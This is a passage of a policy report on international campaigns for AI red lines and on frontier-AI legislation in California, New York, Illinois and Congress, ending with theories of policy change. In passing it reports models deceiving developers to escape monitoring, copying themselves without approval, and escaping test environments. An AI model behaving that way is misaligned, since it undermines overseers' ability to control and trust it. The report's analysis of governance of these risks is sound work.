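The oldest campaign for an AI red line concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Human-rights and disarmament groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. Governments have discussed these weapons at the UN since 2014, in a forum where any member can block a decision. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to conclude a treaty by 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) shows that on 24 November 2026 he was still asking them to start negotiating one.

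In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed red lines for AI systems in general. According to their statement, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its developers about its ability to do these things. The scientists could not bind their governments, but their statement is evidence that experts in rival countries fear some of the same dangers.

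The Global Call followed on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the campaign. Over 200 prominent people and 50 organisations supported it at launch, and by mid-2026 the organisers counted more than 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the chemical weapons inspectorate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but no large American developer did.

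The signatories of the *Global Call* urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and ensure they were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They did not say what the lines should be. The call's website gives examples, but the organisers endorse none of them and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

To enforce the red lines, the organisers suggest a treaty, national regulators that license advanced AI, and an independent body modelled on the IAEA to check compliance. Governments have not adopted the licensing or inspections that the full proposal depends on. Under the organisers' suggested timetable, governments would only have to invite or launch negotiations by the end of 2026.

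### Testing "no self-replication"

The organisers want red lines to be clear and verifiable. One of their examples would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". *AI governance through global red lines* treats self-replication as easier to define than power-seeking, because copying is an identifiable action. An agent that copied its weights to a rented server without permission would clearly cross the line. Other cases are less clear:

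- A cloud service automatically starts more copies of a model when customers are waiting. Nobody approves each copy, though the company approved the system. Unless standing permission counts, the rule would ban an ordinary way of running a website.
- An agent starts 50 helpers, all running the same model, to finish a report. The weights stay where they were, but there are now 51 agents instead of one. The wording doesn't settle whether this is replication.
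- A hobbyist downloads an open model and tells it to spread to as many computers as it can. The model has explicit human authorisation, so the wording seems to permit one of the most dangerous cases.
- An engineer asks an agent to improve some training code, and the next model turns out far more capable than anyone expected. The engineer authorised the task but not the size of the improvement.

The word "capable" is the rule's biggest problem. Copying a model means copying files, so an agent that can operate a computer could probably copy itself if it had access to its own weights. Read literally, the rule might prohibit most advanced agents. If the rule covered only actual copying, investigators could look for evidence in server logs, but they would find it after the copy had escaped.

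A narrower rule would work better: no AI system may copy its own weights to a computer its operator has not approved. Companies could understand it, and investigators could often prove a breach. But it would not cover self-improvement, which worries many of the campaign's supporters more.

### Testing "no impersonation of humans"

This phrase covers at least three different rules. The *Global Call* version prohibits AI systems that deceive users into believing they are talking to a human, without disclosing that they are AI. *AI governance through global red lines* contains two others. One stops people from directing AI to mimic someone, and the other requires that AI never present itself as a human being. The rules give different answers in ordinary situations:

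| Case | AI must not hide what it is | Nobody may direct AI to mimic a person | AI must never claim to be human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's chatbot calls itself Emma and customers think she is a person | Breaks the rule | Probably complies, since Emma is nobody in particular | Complies if it never says it is human |
| A patient who has lost her voice speaks through an AI copy of it | Complies, since a human is speaking | Breaks the rule | Probably complies |
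| A user asks a chatbot to play a sea captain in a story | Complies, since the user knows | Probably complies | Breaks the rule if applied literally |
| An AI assistant answers emails in its owner's name | Unclear, since the recipient may not count as a "user" | Breaks the rule, though the owner agreed | Breaks the rule if it writes as the owner |

The disclosure rule gives the most sensible results and is fairly easy to check, because an official can contact a company and see whether its chatbot is identified as AI. But a fraudster running a downloaded model would ignore the rule, and fraud is already illegal. An undisclosed bank chatbot also doesn't seem dangerous enough to prohibit regardless of its benefits. The EU treats disclosure as a transparency duty and does not list undisclosed chatbots among its prohibited practices, which seems about right.

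### The case for starting with a minimal ban

The organisers call red lines the lowest common denominator on which governments can agree. Rival governments can all fear an engineered pandemic, even if they have different political systems and disagree about AI's benefits. They should also lose little by banning a few extreme things, since they presumably don't want to do them anyway.

This argument has some historical support. Governments negotiated treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War. The later Chemical Weapons Convention created an inspectorate, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. The biological weapons treaty is a less encouraging precedent, because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Most behavioural red lines for AI would be closer to the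 biological weapons treaty, because inspectors would have no stockpile to count.

The organisers also report that participants in every workshop independently raised the same six dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. The agreement is encouraging, though people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already.

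Other supporters have different priorities. Global Partners Digital, a human-rights organisation, asked in *Drawing the Line* (2026) for red lines on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. It argued that these would create no new obligations, because human-rights law already requires governments to show that such practices are lawful, necessary and proportionate. This list overlaps with the six dangers mainly on manipulation. Both groups can support "red lines" as long as nobody has to choose which ones to negotiate first.

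### Signatures without obligations

Critics can object that vague red lines attract signatures because they don't require anyone to do anything. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The organisers cite this as an existing red line. But the recommendation is not binding, and governments with extensive surveillance systems, including China's, accepted it.

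Supporters reply that definitions can improve over time. *AI governance through global red lines* recommends first identifying clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Developers would have to prove compliance once the line was precise enough. The method is sensible, but the article's own example shows that the definitions still need much work. It suggests defining power-seeking as an action that gives an AI system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which could include installing useful software.

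Another objection is that the major powers disagree about surveillance and weapons, so even a short list would divide them. *Dialogue as Governance* (Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, 2026) compared the statements governments made for the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human-rights law. The joint statement from China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan's statement did not mention them either, so the division is not simply between democracies and authoritarian states.

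The United States has its own objections. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Department of War ruled out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the company refused to lift those limits. The organisers present this refusal, along with an open letter from more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees, as a sign of growing support for red lines. The refusal also suggests that the American government did not want a supplier to impose these two limits, both of which are on the organisers' list of red lines.

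The organisers answer that a treaty can begin without the great powers, as the 1997 ban on landmines did. That treaty protects people in the countries that join it, even when others stay out. A treaty on frontier AI might still help establish a norm without the United States and China, but it would do much less, because it would not cover most of the developers it was meant to restrain.

### What governments had agreed by early December 2026

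The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act has prohibited certain practices since February 2025, including harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, some biometric categorisation and some live facial recognition in public places. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover. But the bans cover only uses of AI, exempt military and national-security systems, and allow police to use live facial recognition in some serious cases.

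The clearest red line shared by the United States and China is that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024. The statement was easy to make because neither government wanted to give up that decision. It included no means of verification, and it allows AI to influence the decision. For example, a president who received an AI-generated warning that missiles would arrive in ten minutes would still decide how to respond, but would rely largely on that warning. Guterres gave a broader warning in November 2026, when he told the Security Council that integrating AI with nuclear command, control and communications would be "a recipe for catastrophe".

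Trump and Xi went somewhat further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering "major" military actions. The difference is large, since a single drone strike is a military decision but may not be a major action. In the published remarks, Bessent did not define "major" or explain how either country would check on the other.

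Wu (2026) reported in *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments had already agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could help in a crisis, but it doesn't prohibit anything.

The UN put red lines on its agenda but reached no agreement on them. Guterres named them as one of his four priorities at the Geneva Dialogue in July, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He also wanted independent verification (Arete News, 2026, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*).

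Later that month, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said there that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Trump had told the Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology, "not rein it in".

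In Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's position sounds closer to the campaign's, but a general commitment to human control doesn't specify anything Chinese developers would have to stop doing.

The organisers' timetable for 2026 had produced the following results by early December:

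| Suggested step | Result |
|---|---|
| Governments endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February | The organisers held a workshop during the summit, but their account of progress mentions no endorsement |
| The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief on clear and verifiable red lines | The panel published a brief on the risks of misaligned AI agents |
| The Geneva Dialogue in July produces a document summarising a set of red lines | The co-chairs published a summary of the discussions, which binds nobody |
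| The General Assembly invites negotiations, or willing governments launch them, by the end of December | Neither appears to have happened |

In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the civil-society project CADE identified access to AI, capacity building, human rights and child protection as recurring themes in Geneva. Ayalew and colleagues thought access to AI was the subject most likely to produce real commitments, but such commitments would not restrain frontier developers.

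The September declaration by 22 countries on human control of AI came closest to the ministerial statement the organisers wanted, but it contained no specific prohibition. This report therefore classes prohibited uses as *adopted* within the EU and the international agreement as *still pending*. The framework Guterres proposed in Barbados would not be due until late 2027. Trump and Xi had one more meeting planned before the campaign's deadline, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but their main unfinished business there was tariffs.

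## Strong proposals that survived in weakened form

No government has signed a treaty containing the campaign's red lines, but some American states passed laws on frontier models after removing the strongest provisions from the original bills. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have prohibited the release of dangerous models. Exactly a year later, he signed a law that mainly requires developers to publish how they manage the risks.

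### How to recognise dilution

Legislators rewrite almost every bill before they pass it, so a change alone doesn't show dilution. A fair comparison checks whether the enacted text keeps each of five features of the original proposal: the duties it creates, the parties it covers, the body that enforces it, the penalties, and any power to stop a model. The proposal is *diluted* if it lost the part meant to constrain behaviour, and merely narrower if the law covers fewer developers or dangers but constrains those developers as tightly as before.

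Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and that users can easily get around the model's refusals. The original bill would have barred 20 companies from releasing such a model. If the final law bars only five of them, legislators have narrowed the bill. If it lets all 20 release the model as long as they publish their test results, legislators have diluted it.

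Penalties and enforcers are harder to judge. A fine constrains a company only if it costs more than the company gains by breaking the rule, and the power to stop a model has little effect if the enforcer lacks the staff to use it. Narrowing a proposal can also weaken it if the exempted companies are the ones its sponsors most wanted to restrain.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (the threshold in Biden's order) and models of similar ability. Before training one, a developer would have had to rule out hazardous capabilities or adopt precautions, including the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to certify compliance every year, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department.

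In August, legislators dropped the division and the threat of perjury charges. They replaced the requirement for "reasonable assurance" of safety with one for "reasonable care", and stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties for poor safety practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic had suggested several of these changes. Both houses passed the August text, which Newsom then vetoed.

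According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, that text would still have required developers to have safety protocols, protection against hackers and a working shutdown mechanism before training began. They would have had to assess each model before deployment and hire an independent auditor, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the list of models covered.

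The August amendments weakened SB 1047, but releasing the nerve-agent model would still have been illegal under the amended text, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it.

The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode Justice. Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the U.S. House. After the August amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

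In his veto message, Newsom argued that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large models. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where the technology was heading. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and said that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe consequences.

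### SB 53, one year later

Newsom asked a group of experts to supply the missing study. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), which Wiener used to write SB 53.

The July version of SB 53 was already much weaker than SB 1047. According to the committee's analysis of that version, also titled *SB 53* (2025), developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but would not have needed the ability to do so. That version did require annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop.

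In early September, legislators removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the annual revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. The committee says these changes were meant to satisfy opponents. They did not come from Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, who had emphasised independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on company size because small companies can build powerful models.

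| | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as amended in August 2024 and vetoed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and companies covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or of similar ability | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million |
| Main safety duty | Rule out hazardous capabilities or take set precautions | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
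| Shutdown capability | Required unless the developer rules out hazardous capabilities | Required before training | Not required |
| Checks on compliance | The developer certifies it under penalty of perjury | Annual independent audit | No audit |
| New agency | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models | None, but the state's emergency office receives incident reports |
| Liability and penalties | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30% | If the model causes harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30%, plus possible damages | Up to $1 million per violation, with no special liability for harm |
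| Power to stop a model | Attorney general, through a court | Attorney general, through a court | None |

The higher revenue threshold narrows which developers are covered, but the other losses dilute the requirements themselves. Under SB 53, the developer of the nerve-agent model would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model. The release itself would break the law only if the developer's own framework forbade it, and the developer could rewrite the framework first, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

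A company that broke its framework could pay the fine and carry on. One with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the largest fine for a single violation. Under the vetoed bill, a company whose model cost $1 billion in computing power and caused serious harm could have faced a first penalty of $100 million.

SB 53 also narrowly defines the incidents a developer must report. Under the July 2025 draft, any unauthorised access to model weights would have counted. In the final version, theft of the weights or loss of control counts only if somebody is injured or killed. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no known injuries, so a developer might not have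 to report a similar breach.

Anthropic said that it and many other frontier companies already followed the practices SB 53 requires, so the law is useful mainly because it stops them from quietly giving those practices up. In a letter the committee quotes, Anthropic supported the bill partly because competition could tempt developers to reduce their safety work and disclosures. The law also bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers.

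Labour unions, child-safety groups and most of the AI safety nonprofits joined Anthropic in supporting the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators made further changes. They called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive, and argued that the revenue threshold would exempt risky models from smaller companies such as China's DeepSeek.

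Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), he said the bill struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive. Wiener thanked him for helping to refine it.

Newsom's veto message does not explain well why he signed SB 53 after rejecting SB 1047. The lighter burden on developers is a better explanation than any improvement in how the law chose its targets. SB 53 also concentrates on the largest models and takes no account of where a company deploys them, and its revenue threshold excludes even more companies. It dropped the binding safety duties and large penalties, although Newsom had called for safety protocols and severe consequences in his message. A badly drawn threshold arguably matters less when the duty is only to publish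 reports, and by 2025 Newsom had the study he wanted, but that study supported the audits that legislators removed.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but the idea behind it, a state law that stops developers from releasing unreasonably dangerous models, survived in weakened form.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Amendments had already removed its outside evaluators, but the bill still prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

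Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. By the same test, the RAISE Act is diluted too, because the developer of the nerve-agent model could release it after publishing the required documents.

However, Hochul's changes created an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers, and SB 53 has no equivalent. New York's law also kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. A specialist office may find violations that a general prosecutor would miss, though it would still mostly check whether companies had followed their own rules.

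The Illinois law of 2026, SB 315, restored the outside audits. The committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later California bill, describes SB 315 as largely a copy of California's law with an annual independent audit added. Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need. They must assess the company's internal controls and report any serious departure from the law's requirements. The company must publish a summary of their findings. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill.

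These audits do not restore SB 1047's main duty. If the nerve-agent developer had written a permissive framework, an honest auditor could report that the company had fully complied with it. An audit is more useful against a company that promises to be careful and then breaks that promise.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, members of Congress Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, they introduced its central parts as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would create national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also override state laws on those three subjects, including laws in California, New York and Illinois.

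The bill divides developers into three groups. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish reports and disclose incidents. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework, join a public register and pay for an annual independent audit. The largest developers, about five companies, must also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation.

The bill requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in the June draft. It also covers loss of control and unauthorised access to weights even when nobody suffers harm, so it would require a report in many cases that SB 53 does not cover. But the sponsors left out the draft's protections for whistleblowers, so an employee who told the government about an incident might lose their job for it.

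The FRONTIER Act also lets the federal government stop a model, a power that California and New York gave up. If the commerce secretary finds in writing that a catastrophe is imminent, the secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days, and then for another 90. The secretary can renew the order only on a fresh finding. A developer that ignored the order could face fines of up to $10 million a day. For the nerve-agent developer, those fines could easily exceed the gain from releasing early.

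The enforcer might be unable or unwilling to use this power. The bill provides no money for the office that would run the system and gives it no power to demand documents. Only the organisations assessing the five or so largest companies would have to warn the secretary of an imminent catastrophe, so a smaller developer's dangerous model could easily go unnoticed. The secretary would not have to act on any warning. On paper, the FRONTIER Act would be stronger than SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general go to court but would not have let officials issue such an order themselves. In practice, the difference would depend on funding and on the secretary's willingness to act.

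*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an outline for a federal law, goes further on developers' duties. The government would sort models into hazard levels and set the safeguards for each level, as it does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards. The nerve-agent developer would have to meet a government standard that it could not rewrite, whereas under the FRONTIER Act developers would still write their own frameworks. But agencies would first have to agree on the hazard levels, and the outline gives them only six months.

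### First step or substitute

Supporters of a weak law often defend it as a first step. It can create offices and definitions that a stronger law can use, and it can make companies less afraid of regulation. Others argue that a weak law reduces political demand for a strong one, because legislators can tell voters they have dealt with the problem and companies can ask for time to see how the existing rules work.

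If SB 53 was a first step, California proposals after September 2025 should restore what it left out, preferably by building on it. If it left no demand for further legislation, its supporters should move on to other subjects, or lose because the state already has a law.

At least some campaigners still wanted much more after Newsom signed SB 53. Less than four months later, in January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would create an independent California AI Safety Commission to regulate frontier companies.

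Audits are the clearest test, because legislators had removed them from SB 53. Despite several attempts, no bill requiring independent AI audits had become law in California by July 2026. Business groups had argued that the AI auditing profession barely existed and that nobody had set standards for it, and the committee agreed that this was the main obstacle. The problem is circular, since few people will train as auditors if no company has to hire one.

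Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that set rules for AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires the state to establish a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and, from then on, bars unregistered auditors from carrying out audits the law covers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) also describes a framework for auditors.

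Neither law seems to require a frontier developer to hire one of them. In June, supporters described SB 813 as part of a voluntary system, and under the draft a company would not be liable merely for failing to meet its standards. The clause removed from SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. The register is due in 2029, so California could still start audits in 2030, but legislators would have to pass the requirement again.

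OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. The Business Software Alliance opposed them because national and international standards were still developing. The California Chamber of Commerce had asked for clear professional standards but opposed an early draft of SB 813, partly because a seven-person commission could not understand every industry that uses AI. That criticism of the commission's design is reasonable, but it also shows that companies can keep finding objections after the state has answered earlier ones, which counts against the idea that each weak law makes the next one easier.

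The strongest evidence for the first-step view is an 18 November report from California's Government Operations Agency, which recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would also need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These recommendations would restore most of SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill. They would go further on emergency shutdowns, because SB 1047 would have required the attorney general to ask a court to order one.

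The report also proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which SB 1047 did not address. The governor's office limits the term to an AI model designing its own successor without human input, so a developer might avoid the cap by having an engineer approve each design without really understanding it.

None of this was law by early December. Newsom was about to leave office, so he could recommend strong measures without negotiating or signing them. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Industry groups did not yet have a bill to amend, and SB 53 had lost its audit requirement only in the last weeks before it passed.

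California's experience disproves the claim that a weak law always ends demand for a strong one. Fourteen months after signing SB 53, the same governor was asking for more than he had vetoed. But this doesn't show that SB 53 caused his request. His office pointed to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments, and to companies' efforts to automate AI research. California might have reached the same recommendations sooner if it had passed nothing in 2025.

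Comparing California with Congress makes the incidents look more important. Congress had no earlier frontier law to build on, yet its members also proposed a power to suspend dangerous models in the summer of 2026. Illinois had no earlier law either and adopted compulsory audits at the first attempt, but it borrowed most of the text of its law from SB 53. That supports a more modest version of the first-step view, in which a weak law gives other governments a tested draft to add to.

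SB 53's own process for learning from experience had hardly started. The state emergency office's first summary of safety incidents and the technology department's first advice on updating the law's definitions are not due until January 2027. If legislators use those documents to write Becerra's bill, that will be better evidence that the weak law helped. The summary may contain few incidents, however, because SB 53 requires developers to report so few.

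## How theories of policy-making explain which proposals moved

Politicians in California and in Congress asked for stronger AI laws in 2026, after several models escaped from test environments. Alarming events do not always have that effect. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the expert warnings that followed worried many legislators, but Congress passed no licensing law. Political scientists have three well-known theories of why governments ignore a proposal for years and then suddenly take it up, and these two episodes can be used to test them.

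### Multiple streams

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, developed multiple streams theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He thought that problems, solutions and politics develop mostly separately, and that a proposal has a good chance only when all three come together.

In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as something the government should fix. They can reach this view because of a statistic or a "focusing event", a sudden, visible event that moves a problem up the political agenda. In the policy stream, specialists circulate and revise ideas, often for years before anyone in power takes an interest. The ideas that survive are workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to approve them. The political stream consists of the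 public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. A "policy window" opens when a new problem or a change of government makes action possible. Someone, whom Kingdon called a "policy entrepreneur", then has to connect a prepared solution to the problem before attention moves elsewhere.

The blog post *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* describes a woman who was asked to explain the risks of AI to a California state senator and worked out what to say in the car on the way to his office. A few months later, she learned that he had taken her words to heart and was thinking about how he could help. The post presents this as one part of the story behind SB 1047. Kingdon's theory leaves room for accidents like this conversation, which no theory could have predicted.

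The theory predicts that AI licensing will pass only when officials see frontier models as an urgent problem, have a workable scheme ready and serve leaders who want to act. A government adopting a scheme that nobody had prepared, or that its own leaders opposed, would count against the theory. So would proposals that kept failing when all three conditions were met.

The EU's AI Act fits the theory quite well. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, so European legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to an existing bill, while Congress had no comparable bill.

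### Advocacy coalitions

Paul Sabatier proposed the advocacy coalition framework in 1988. He argued that officials, campaigners, companies and researchers form alliances based on shared beliefs, which usually last a decade or more. Their deepest beliefs, such as how far to trust markets, hardly ever change, and their beliefs about a policy area, such as whether a government should be able to block an AI model, rarely do. They compromise much more easily on details. For example, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that David Sacks dropped his opposition to the June order once the review period fell from 90 days to 30.

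In Sabatier's original version, a government's basic policy changes only after a shock from outside the policy area, such as an economic crisis or a change of government, and even a shock may not be enough. The framework therefore predicts that the same organisations will fight over one AI bill after another, and that concessions will win over few opponents. It would count against the framework if many organisations changed sides without a shock, or if a government reversed its basic policy while the same coalition stayed in power.

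California's SB 1047 and SB 53 provide a rough test. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists the California Chamber of Commerce, the Association of National Advertisers and the R Street Institute among the groups criticising SB 1047. Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce also resisted the much weaker SB 53 a year later. Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047 and, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), also sponsored SB 53.

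This result is more impressive because Leicht (2024) predicted it. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht noted that many critics of SB 1047 had kept opposing the bill despite real concessions, and expected them to mobilise again as soon as anyone proposed another safety bill.

OpenAI is harder to fit into the theory. It favoured licensing in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in September 2026 urged members of Congress to pass "foundational AI safety legislation" (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, the company supports federal institutions that can update safety standards, but warns against writing today's industry structure into law. Later versions of Sabatier's framework predict that businesses will change position more readily than groups that campaign for a cause.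 That accounts for OpenAI's behaviour but makes the framework less useful for AI, where companies are among the most powerful participants.

The alliances behind the EU's AI Act also depended on more than shared beliefs. Leicht writes that safety advocates mainly wanted the rules for general-purpose models, but ended up defending the whole bill alongside civil-society groups with a much broader agenda when it was in danger of failing.

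### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that a small group of officials and companies often controls a policy for decades, helped by the subject's favourable public image. Critics make little progress until that image worsens and they find another institution willing to listen, such as a different committee or court. Attention then attracts more attention, and policy can change a great deal in a short time.

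*Estimation of Several Political Action Effects of Energy Prices* (2015) applied the theory to American energy policy, using congressional hearings on oil and gas as a measure of attention. The pattern of hearings was roughly stable from 1945 until the late 1960s and changed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973. When crude oil prices quadrupled, the federal government responded with conservation measures, including lower speed limits, a return to daylight saving time and restrictions on petrol sales. A burst of attention gives many proposals a chance at once, so the theory is little help in predicting which will win.

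For AI, punctuated equilibrium theory predicts long periods when strong proposals fail, followed by sudden changes in several institutions. Rules that tightened gradually as models became more dangerous would be evidence against it. Federal policy since 2022 has changed abruptly three times, with an executive order in 2023, its repeal in 2025 and new controls in 2026. But three abrupt changes in less than four years do not show the long stability the theory also predicts.

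### Which events federal officials noticed

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) is the most detailed application of these ideas to US federal AI policy. Schiff read 63 documents, about 2,300 pages, that the federal government had selected as its key AI strategy papers from 2016 to 2020. He used Kingdon's categories to label more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions and events they mentioned.

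Nearly 96 per cent of the focusing events in these documents were what Schiff called traditional: technical advances, military and geopolitical developments, adoption by industry or government, victories in games, and expert warnings. The rest were scandals, disasters and protests, which only 10 documents mentioned, compared with 40 that mentioned a traditional event. Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents, but most of the solutions officials proposed were familiar ones such as research funding and technical education. Schiff suggested that privacy did relatively well because it seemed to have technical fixes, whereas reducing inequality conflicted with other American policy goals. Both explanations come from Kingdon's account of how ideas survive.

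*Bridging the Gap* (2021) had concluded instead that high-profile incidents played a key role in AI policy. Its examples were the resistance to a discriminatory algorithm in Britain's visa system, a law on AI in job interviews and a California law requiring bots to identify themselves. Both findings could be right, because none of these examples involves the federal government. Schiff studied mainly executive-branch documents, so scandals could also have influenced members of Congress without appearing in his data. He did all the labelling himself, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have made the same choices.

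The journal accepted Schiff's article on 8 December 2022, eight days after ChatGPT's release, so his findings are a fair basis for predicting what happened next. Those predictions are only partly correct. Mythos was a technical advance with obvious military uses, the kind of event that federal agencies had noticed before. But ChatGPT was also a technical advance, and the warnings of 2023 came from experts, so both episodes belong mostly in the traditional category.

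### Why the shocks of 2026 moved more

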